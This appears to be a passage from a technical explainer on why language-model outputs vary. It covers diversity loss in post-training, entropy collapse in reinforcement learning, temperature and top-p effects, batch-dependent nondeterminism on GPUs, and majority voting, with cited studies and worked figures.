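Other researchers attribute the loss of diversity to preference training. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study by Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO, a form of preference training, reduced it. After post-training, all the sampled answers had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions.

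These results may be compatible, because a training stage can only remove variety that earlier stages have left. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, all descended from the same base model. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average difference in meaning between them, excluding any reasoning before the answer. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

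| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from the reasoning of only two teachers and lost most of its diversity immediately. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources and kept more of its diversity until DPO. Both ended with nearly the same diversity. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data, because the developers built Instruct on top of the model from Think's first stage. The 38% in the table is Instruct's net loss, after it regained some of the diversity that Think had lost.

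On story prompts, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories used different words to tell much the same story, so someone who read only a few could easily miss the loss of variety. A separate language model, acting as judge, still preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

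The share of the lost variety that was useful depends on the task. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on only the correct outputs for six tasks with checkable answers. If post-training had only removed mistakes, these outputs would have stayed as varied as before. This was nearly true for one set of programming problems, where less than 10% of the loss remained among correct outputs. The figure was around 60% for school mathematics and 83% for prompts with strict formatting instructions.

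The narrowing also doesn't come from reasoning before answering. When Karouzos and colleagues made Think answer without reasoning, its accuracy on school mathematics fell by 18%, but on almost every task its answers became no more varied. The format of a chat may matter more. Yun, An and colleagues report in *The Price of Format* that the special markers developers place around each turn of a conversation make a model's answers to open-ended prompts more alike, even at a high temperature.

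### Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards can push a model's entropy almost to zero. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without any measures to keep entropy from falling. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. After 800 steps, both were more than 90% complete.

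Two fitted numbers, a and b, were enough to describe each model's path:

R = −a exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on held-out problems, and H is the average entropy per token on the training problems. Since exp(H) is in effect a branching factor, accuracy under the formula rises linearly as the branching factor falls towards 1, where entropy is zero and accuracy reaches its ceiling, b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

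The reason for the collapse lies in how these methods assign credit. In a common one, GRPO, the model writes several solutions to each problem. Each solution gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six solutions out of eight are right, each right one has an advantage of about +0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others. Cui and colleagues show that for a small step of size η, under simplifying assumptions, the entropy after a given context changes by about

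ΔH ≈ −η Cov( ln π(y), π(y) A(y) )

where A is the advantage and Cov the covariance over the possible choices. When the likely choices are also the good ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. When a rare choice turns out well, entropy can rise, as it did in the table when the reward went to C. A competent model's favourite choices are usually good, and the covariance stayed positive throughout training, most strongly on easy problems.

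A tiny fraction of tokens caused most of the fall in entropy. At the first step, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 over all tokens. Cui and colleagues therefore limited updates only on those tokens, either by leaving a few of them out (Clip-Cov) or by penalising large changes to them (KL-Cov). With KL-Cov, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as the level it settled at in ordinary training. Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

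Those gains show that the ceiling is specific to a particular way of training. KL-Cov improved both accuracy and entropy, so a gain in accuracy does not always require a loss of entropy. Cui and colleagues also note that studies with other starting models or data sources found different entropy patterns.

The 93% of diversity that RL-Zero kept does not necessarily conflict with entropy near zero, because Karouzos and colleagues compared the meanings of final answers, while Cui and colleagues measured the choice of individual tokens. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled at temperature 0.6, which narrows a base model considerably, so there was less variety to lose. RL-Zero's variety came with low accuracy. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

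### Does it narrow what a model can solve?

A model that puts nearly all its probability on one approach will do well if the approach works and will fail every time if it doesn't. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. Its pass@1 is 5%, but with 256 attempts per problem it will almost certainly solve all ten. After post-training, it might solve six of them 90% of the time and never solve the other four. Pass@1 would then rise to 54%, while pass@256 would drop from nearly 100% to 60%.

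*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) kept falling.

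They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably without teaching it new ones. A trained model could solve almost no problems that its base model could not, and the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. But fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning raised pass@k at every k.

Luck probably doesn't explain most of the problems the base model solves, though it can produce some right answers over hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. Luck is also an unlikely explanation in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests.

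Low entropy explains only part of the effect. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Raising the temperature only rescales the probabilities the model already has, so it can't bring back a solution that training has made extremely unlikely. Adding a small penalty during training for moving away from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

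Papers from 2026 have complicated the conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of totals. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more stopped being solvable, so the totals hid the gain. Chance explains some of these changes, because a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 256 yields no success in 256 attempts 37% of the time. Chance is a weaker explanation for a second experiment, in which updating the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's.

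*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a reason why better use of existing skills can let a model solve new problems. The chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. Practice on easier problems could produce that improvement before the model ever completes the long proof.

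The losses seem to fall on problems that the base model rarely solved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training samples only a few attempts at such a problem, so the model can settle on a common wrong approach before it samples the rare right one. If all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For this reason, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the hardest problems need some outside structure before rewards can help. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's choices where the model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

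Part of the disagreement is about what "can solve" means. Softmax gives every token some probability, so without truncation a base model could in principle produce any solution, and the limit of 256 attempts is a practical one. Yue and colleagues make a strong case that, within a limited number of attempts, models lost solutions through the training they examined. Their stronger claim, that reinforcement learning is bounded by the base model, no longer holds in general. They studied models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results don't establish a limit for larger models trained for longer.

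### Keeping the variety, or getting it back

Some developers now train for variety directly. *PRISM* (2026) gives a model a control for reaching different kinds of solution, and reports that this keeps attempts varied during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses special tokens that each trigger a different mode of answering. Karouzos and colleagues suggest the simpler precaution of drawing supervised fine-tuning examples from more than one or two teachers.

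Users who can't retrain a model can change the prompt to get more varied outputs. *Verbalized Sampling* tries a prompt that asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. A model that always tells the same joke may still write a varied list, because the most likely list is varied. In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of a direct request and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

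The probabilities may be unnecessary, since a plain request for many answers did about as well in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026). With up to 100 answers per question, adding probabilities changed coverage from 92% to 94% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 93% to 87% for GPT-4o. Either way, the variety is still in the model after post-training, but separate runs of the ordinary prompt don't produce it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* finds the fault in the token scores themselves and traces it to instruction training.

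### Repetition within and across models

A model that repeats itself might still differ from other models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* notes that different models use different character names most often, such as Elara for Google's Gemma and Elias for some others. In that case, a reader could get variety by using several models.

*Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), describes repetition within a single model and similarity between different models on open-ended questions. Karouzos and colleagues cite it for the finding that post-trained models give very similar outputs across a wide range of families and sizes. Similarity between models is not run-to-run variation, but it suggests that agreement among several models may be weaker evidence than independent confirmation.

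Models from 2026 still have strong default choices. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested how randomly models including Gemini 3.1, Claude 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 choose between options. Every model overwhelmingly chose positive wording over negative wording such as "10% failure rate", except Qwen 3.6 when prompted in English. Most models also favoured an option labelled C whatever it stood for, and "Maybe" over "Yes" and "No". Choices between visual patterns were more random, though Gemini consistently preferred regular patterns and Claude slightly irregular ones.

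## How much does the temperature setting matter, and can the randomness be switched off?

Between 0 and 1, temperature has little effect on the accuracy of large post-trained models, but a high setting can greatly reduce the accuracy of small models and base models. Setting it to zero removes the random draw, although rounding in the arithmetic can still change the output. People who run a model on their own hardware can prevent these rounding effects, but doing so slows the model down. Users of the newest commercial models have no way to prevent them, and several of those models no longer accept a temperature setting.

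### Accuracy at four settings

Yang and colleagues tested five Llama-based models on 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The models reasoned step by step before answering. The temperature was 0.6 or 1, and top-p was 0.9 or 1.0, which keeps every token. The table shows average accuracy over 64 trials, in percent, and the relative loss between the first setting and the last.

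| Model | 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 0.6, top-p 1.0 | 1, top-p 0.9 | 1, top-p 1.0 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 3.3% |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 63.5 | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3 | 65.7 | 62.7 | 59.7 | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 50.5 | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0 | 53.5 | 47.0 | 37.0 | 31.5% |

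Yang and colleagues conclude that sampling settings barely affect post-trained models, with losses typically under 10%, while base models lose up to 31%. The large assistant fits this conclusion, and the distilled model, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, just about fits. But the small assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lost 19.8%, slightly more than the large base model.

Size and post-training seem to matter about equally here. At 8 billion parameters, the base model lost 31.5% of its accuracy and the assistant lost 19.8%. At 70 billion, the losses were 18.6% and 3.3%. In percentage points, though, size made little difference without post-training. The loss fell from 17 points to 14.5 between the small and large base models, and from 12.5 to 2.6 between the assistants. The small and large models again come from different releases.

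Yang and colleagues explain the pattern by the branching factor. If a model has few plausible next tokens, the settings have little to change. This explanation fits some of the models. The small assistant and the large base model both had a branching factor of 1.31 on these questions, and they lost about the same share of their accuracy. But the distilled model had the lowest branching factor of the five, 1.23, and still lost three times as much as the large assistant, which had a branching factor of 1.28. The loss must also depend on how often an alternative leads to a wrong answer and how well the model recovers from it.

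Temperature and top-p also interact. For the small assistant, turning off top-p at temperature 0.6 lowered the score by 1.5 points, and raising the temperature with top-p on lowered it by 5.5 points. Doing both lowered it by 12.5 points. The settings interact because temperature controls how much probability unlikely tokens hold. A token that is one five-hundredth as likely as the most likely token at temperature 1 is only about one thirty-thousandth as likely at 0.6, which leaves top-p little to remove. Advice about temperature is therefore of little use without a top-p value.

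### Greedy decoding compared with sampling

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always lead to the most probable answer. Suppose a solution can start with A (40% likely), B (35%) or C (25%), and that A leads to a wrong answer while B and C lead to the right one. Greedy decoding is then wrong every time, and sampling is right 60% of the time. If A leads to the right answer and the others don't, greedy decoding is always right and sampling is right only 40% of the time. Only experiments can show which case is more common.

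*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1, without top-p. Greedy decoding usually scored higher, especially in programming. With greedy decoding, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 58.5% of the 164 programming tasks in HumanEval, compared with an average of 31.8% over 128 sampled runs. For GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model tested, the figures were 89.6% and 84.1%. But sampling did slightly better for most models on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to fairly simple open-ended requests, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct also did better with sampling on a corrected version of MMLU.

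The choice between greedy decoding and sampling can change which model scores higher. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical requests, Qwen2-7B scored 23.7 and Llama-3-8B 23.5 with greedy decoding. With sampling, Llama led by 18.4 to 16.1.

Song and colleagues found no consistent effect of size on the variation between runs in post-trained models with 0.5 to 34 billion parameters. But they measured variation by the standard deviation of the total score, which can mislead because a model that fails nearly every problem gets nearly the same score every time. When sampling on HumanEval, Qwen2-0.5B solved 10.8% of the tasks with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and Qwen2-7B solved 48.2% with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The second standard deviation is also suspiciously large, because it can't exceed 3.9 points if the outcomes of the 164 tasks vary independently. Something other than separate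 random draws must have affected those runs.

The average loss from sampling is a better guide, and in the Qwen2 family it does shrink with size:

| Model | School maths, greedy | School maths, sampled | Programming, greedy | Programming, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 31.7 | 14.3 | 28.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 63.1 | 36.5 | 40.9 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 48.2 |

The smallest model lost 55% of its correct answers in mathematics, and the largest lost 14%. The Yi-1.5 family shows no such trend. Its models with 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters lost 2%, 2% and 4% in mathematics, and between a quarter and a third in programming.

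An older study, *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024), found no statistically significant change in any model's accuracy at temperatures from 0 to 1, though most models declined slightly. It tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 100 multiple-choice questions, with ten attempts per question at each temperature. A test of this size can easily miss a drop of a few points. Above 1, GPT-3.5's text became incoherent, and its accuracy reached zero at about 1.6.

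The stable averages also hid changes on individual questions. In two parts of a longer exam, GPT-3.5 at temperature zero tended to answer a question correctly in all ten attempts or in none, while at higher temperatures it tended to answer correctly in only some.

Renze and Guven recommended temperature zero for problem solving, but *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they tested only models without extended reasoning. The advice can be harmful for reasoning models, which often get stuck repeating the same text at low temperatures. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, looped in 30% of its temperature-zero responses to problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, while the larger model that taught it barely looped.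 Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the small model's responses were still much longer than its teacher's. Developers typically recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

Newer open models still differ widely in how temperature affects them. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested models on mechanical engineering tasks. Two Gemma 4 models performed about equally well at every temperature from 0 to 1. The 14-billion-parameter ministral-3's success rate fell from 54% to 42% as the temperature rose, while the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b did better at higher temperatures.

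### Using several temperatures at once

*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) tests whether spreading many attempts over several temperatures makes it more likely that at least one succeeds. The researchers ran four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five sets of problems. Each model made 1,024 attempts per problem at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy attempt. On average, the combined attempts solved 7.3 percentage points more problems than the 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.6.

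Making twelve times as many attempts might solve more problems even without varying the temperature, so Wu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B make 13,312 attempts per problem at one temperature on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The extra attempts produced some new correct answers, but GPT-5 judged the reasoning behind them invalid, so Qwen3-4B had probably guessed. Spreading the attempts over different temperatures solved two more problems. This is the right comparison, but it covers one model and one short exam.

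Luck is hard to rule out when comparing temperatures on a single problem. Qwen3-4B was asked how many times the function sin(7π sin(5x)) equals zero between 0 and 2π, and it answered correctly in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. Wu and colleagues take this as a case where one temperature works and another doesn't. But if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, the model would still fail all 1,024 attempts at a given temperature about 14% of the time.

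Average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, as in Renze and Guven's experiment. The two findings are compatible because a problem that goes from no successes to two in a thousand attempts has almost no effect on the average. That improvement matters only to someone who can run thousands of attempts and pick out a correct one.

Wu and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received further reinforcement learning. Each solved 27 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025. But the original model's result included attempts at temperatures from 0 to 1.4, while the trained version's included only attempts at 1.4, so the tie doesn't show that the two are equally capable.

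### Why temperature zero can still give different outputs

At temperature zero, no token is drawn at random, so any variation must come from the scores. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

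Every score in a language model depends on sums of thousands of numbers, and a graphics processor (GPU) works on many parts of such a sum at once. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, normally add these parts in a fixed order when a model generates text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that a common explanation for the variation, that the GPU adds the parts in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

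The order changes when the batch changes. A server saves time by processing requests from many users together, and a kernel may divide its sums differently depending on how many requests there are. With only a few, for example, it may split one long sum between several processor cores so that none sits idle. Running the same batch again would give the same output. But users can't control how busy the server is, so to them the variation is random.

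The resulting differences are tiny and usually change nothing, but they matter when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", where a rounding difference can make "butter" the top choice instead of "eggs". The texts can then diverge, as they can after a random draw.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a single prompt, which Qwen3-8B answered by greedy decoding in five different batches. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the output diverged at the 58th token from the one the model gave when the prompt ran alone. In the three larger batches, of 32 or 128 prompts, the output matched the one from the prompt run alone. Changing the batch can therefore change the answer, but it doesn't always.

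Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, so the texts differed only in wording at this point.

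Longer outputs are more likely to contain a flip. If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of flipping, about 10% of 100-token answers would change, and nearly all 10,000-token answers would. Reasoning models write long outputs, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in their reasoning can lead to different chains of thought and affect their accuracy.

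Rounding also affects outputs above temperature zero, by slightly changing the probabilities the model samples from. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these changes are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and largest for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The changes were similar in size across all the models tested. A model that usually gives one token a probability near 1 should therefore be less affected, because it has fewer near-ties.

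### Fixing the order of the additions

A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds up the numbers for a request in the same order regardless of how many other requests are in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote three operations to be batch-invariant: a normalisation step, matrix multiplication, and attention, which combines information from earlier tokens.

Attention was the hardest, because its sums grow with the length of the text. An ordinary kernel splits each sum into a number of pieces that depends on the load, so it might split a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 at one moment and a different number at another. The new kernel fixes the size of the pieces, so it always splits that sum into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

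With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But the time to generate 1,000 short outputs with Qwen3-8B on one GPU rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with a faster version of attention.

However, batch invariance doesn't ensure that different kinds of hardware produce the same outputs. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the same small model ran on two types of GPU with the same batch-invariant server and the same requests, and its outputs differed in about 58% of calls. But the accuracy of each configuration differed by at most one percentage point, and all nine main conclusions that the study rechecked stayed the same.

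The outputs differ between GPUs because each type uses different kernels, which add numbers in different orders. An earlier remedy does the calculations in a more precise format, which makes flips rare but doesn't rule them out. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, instead made the order depend only on the size of the calculation. Their kernels gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPUs for the model's linear layers, which do most of the matrix multiplication, and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the earlier remedy.

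The number format can change a model's output even on a single GPU. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that the same model gives different greedy outputs in two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. They recalculated the final scores more precisely whenever the top two were close. On one GPU, this raised the share of exactly matching outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points and added only about 4% to the response time. The recalculation stopped helping in batches of eight or more, where most of the error came from earlier in the network.

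### Expert routing and model updates

Many large models are mixtures of experts. For each token, a router scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, and only the few with the highest scores process the token. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is used, and that can alter the result far more than the rounding itself. Some systems also limit how many tokens from each batch an expert can process, so tokens from one user's request can displace those from another's.

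Mixture-of-experts routing doesn't have to add randomness of its own. Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman experiment, uses this routing, and its outputs were all identical once the order of additions was fixed.

Outputs can also differ because a company has updated the model or its servers between runs. A researcher who compares Monday's answers with Friday's could mistake such an update for randomness. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI has warned that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and has offered a "system fingerprint" in its responses to help developers notice changes. Recording the fingerprint where there is one, and running all conditions in mixed order over the same period, reduces the risk.

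The combined effect can be large. In 4,104 experiments with eight models, *Same Prompt, Different Answer* found that models behind commercial interfaces reproduced their own outputs 22.1% of the time at temperature zero with fixed seeds, compared with 95.6% for models run locally.

### What users can still control

Anyone running an open-weight model can choose any temperature. They can also get the same output every time by using greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels and keeping the hardware and software unchanged. This makes the output repeatable but not more reliable. A model split 51 to 49 between two answers will always give the first, and the user won't see how close the second came.

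Commercial models now offer less control. Anthropic tells developers that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, including Opus 5, return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Claude Sonnet 5 does the same on Anthropic's own interface, although OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, says such values are ignored. Anthropic also tells developers to leave out all three settings for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For the earlier Fable 5.1, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature and 0.99 as the only top-p that users may send.

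Anthropic recommends guiding the model with the prompt instead, and offers an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons. It says temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models, so users who relied on it for this have lost less than they may think.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers should remove temperature, top-p and the options that return token probabilities from their requests whenever reasoning is on. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so the restriction always applies to those two.

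As a result, outside researchers can't repeat the experiments of Yang and colleagues or Wu and colleagues on these companies' strongest models, because they can't vary the temperature and, without token probabilities, can't calculate a branching factor in the usual way. Evidence on temperature and branching factor has to come from the companies themselves or from open-weight models, which are generally less capable.

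Researchers can still estimate answer entropy, agreement across samples and pass^k at the default settings by sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting the answers. Precise estimates need a fairly large number of runs. If a model gives an answer half the time, the standard error of the measured share is 16 percentage points with 10 runs and 5 points with 100.

Counts of how often a model repeats its answer are hard to compare between companies. If one company's model repeats its answer in 95% of runs and another's does so in 80%, the first model may have a narrower output distribution, or its developer may sample from it at a lower temperature. A researcher who can't change the temperature can't easily tell which. Changing the effort setting doesn't solve this, because it alters the reasoning as well as the randomness.

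## Do more capable models agree with themselves more often?

On questions with a right answer, more capable models usually give the same answer more often when asked repeatedly. This is partly because a model that is nearly always right must nearly always give the same answer. But larger and post-trained models also tend to repeat their mistakes, so ten identical answers in a row are weaker evidence of correctness than they seem.

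### The chance that two runs agree

Suppose a model gives answer i to a question with probability pᵢ. Two independent runs both give that answer with probability pᵢ², so the chance that they agree on some answer is

A = Σᵢ pᵢ²

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time and has an agreement of 0.25. If a model is right 60% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, each wrong option has a probability of 13.3%, and agreement is 0.36 + 3 × 0.018, or 0.41. At 90% accuracy, with errors spread the same way, agreement is 0.81.

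Now suppose the model gives one particular wrong answer 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly. The sum contains the same four numbers as before, so agreement is still 0.81, but the model is right only 3% of the time.

On an exam of four-option questions, a model's accuracy sets a lower limit on its average agreement with itself. A model with 90% accuracy can't have an agreement below 0.81, and one with 60% accuracy can't fall below 0.41. Accuracy doesn't set an upper limit. A model that gets the same 60% of questions right in every run, and repeats the same wrong answer to each of the others, has an agreement of 1.

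The share of pairs of runs that match is an estimate of how often a model agrees with itself. If ten runs give one answer six times, another three times and a third once, then 15 + 3 = 18 of the 45 pairs match, which is 40%. Squaring each answer's share of the runs and adding the squares gives 46%, which is too high because it also pairs each run with itself.

### Majority voting

Agreement has a practical use in majority voting, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022 under the name self-consistency. The user samples several solutions to the same problem, each with its own reasoning, and extracts the final answer from each. The reasoning no longer matters after that, and the most common final answer wins. For a yes-or-no question, the chance that the vote is right depends on the number of runs as follows (in percent):

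| Chance that one run is right | 3 runs | 11 runs | 101 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 25 | 2 |
| 60 | 65 | 75 | 98 |
| 90 | 97 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |

As the number of runs grows, voting becomes almost certain to select the answer the model is most likely to give, even if that answer is wrong. More runs therefore make the result more reliable only when the most likely answer is right.

With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes. Suppose one model gives the right answer in 40% of runs and each of three wrong answers in 20%. With enough runs, the right answer nearly always wins the vote. Suppose a second model is also right in 40% of runs, but gives one wrong answer in 45% and the other two in 7.5% each. With enough runs, the most common wrong answer nearly always wins, so voting harms this model. Yet the second model agrees with itself more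 often, since two of its runs match with probability 0.37, compared with 0.28 for the first. Averaging numerical answers similarly removes the part of the error that varies between runs and leaves the part that repeats.

Adding more runs helps little once the runs mostly agree. At 90% accuracy, three runs remove more than two thirds of the errors, and 11 remove nearly all.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Runs that share an opening share any mistake in it, so it is better to start each one from the prompt. Yang and colleagues give another reason to branch early. They cut off answers by an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model at the 25th or 200th token and had the model continue from there. Accuracy fell substantially at both points, which they attribute to the model's commitment to its original path. Sampling alone does not easily explain the drop, because a fresh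 continuation of the model's own opening, drawn with the same settings, should on average be exactly as accurate as the original. Something else in the set-up, such as the choice of openings, may have caused it.

### How voting steadies six models

Yang and colleagues also measured how much results vary with the number of votes. They again used 200 MMLU questions, with 64 runs per question at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, and drew votes from those runs 100 times. The table gives the standard deviation in percentage points.

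| Model | 1 vote | 3 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes | Branching factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 14.3 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.23 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 27.8 | 19.5 | 13.2 | 9.2 | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 20.9 | 13.9 | 9.1 | 1.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.5 | 24.6 | 17.3 | 12.9 | 1.31 |
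| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 36.4 | 29.8 | 20.4 | 14.1 | 1.35 |

These figures must describe individual questions, because the total score on 200 questions can't have a standard deviation above 3.5 points if the runs are independent. For a single question, a standard deviation of 31.5 points corresponds to an 89–11 split between right and wrong answers, or the reverse. The larger assistant's 16.4 points correspond to a 97–3 split, and the large reasoning model's 14.3 points to a 98–2 split.

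Greater accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference. At these settings, the 70-billion-parameter base model and the assistant built from it were almost equally accurate, but the base model's standard deviation was far larger. When two models are right equally often, the one that varies less must be repeating more of its mistakes.

Yang and colleagues call the branching factor a strong predictor of this variation. Among models of the same size it does put them in the right order. Across sizes it works less well. The two distilled reasoning models have the same branching factor, 1.23, but the smaller one's standard deviation is nearly twice as large. Size barely changed how many next tokens were plausible, and it changed a great deal how often the final answer came out the same. (Differences between the Llama releases may again play a part.)

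Taking the majority vote of sixteen answers cut the large reasoning model's standard deviation by a factor of 4.5 and the small assistant's by a factor of 2.4. The majority answer becomes stable after a few votes when the split is lopsided, but can take hundreds when it is nearly even. The small assistant's standard deviation still fell by more percentage points because it started higher.

Yang and colleagues conclude that extra votes barely improve performance once the branching factor is low. The standard deviations alone can't establish this, since answers can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

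### Ten repetitions of each question

*Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026), from IBM Research, provides better evidence on accuracy. The researchers gave open models each question ten times at each of three temperatures. They tested 18 different small models (2 to 8 billion parameters) and medium models (roughly 50 to 80 billion), which they count as 26 because some took both of the study's exams. A model answered a question consistently if it chose the same option in at least nine of the ten runs.

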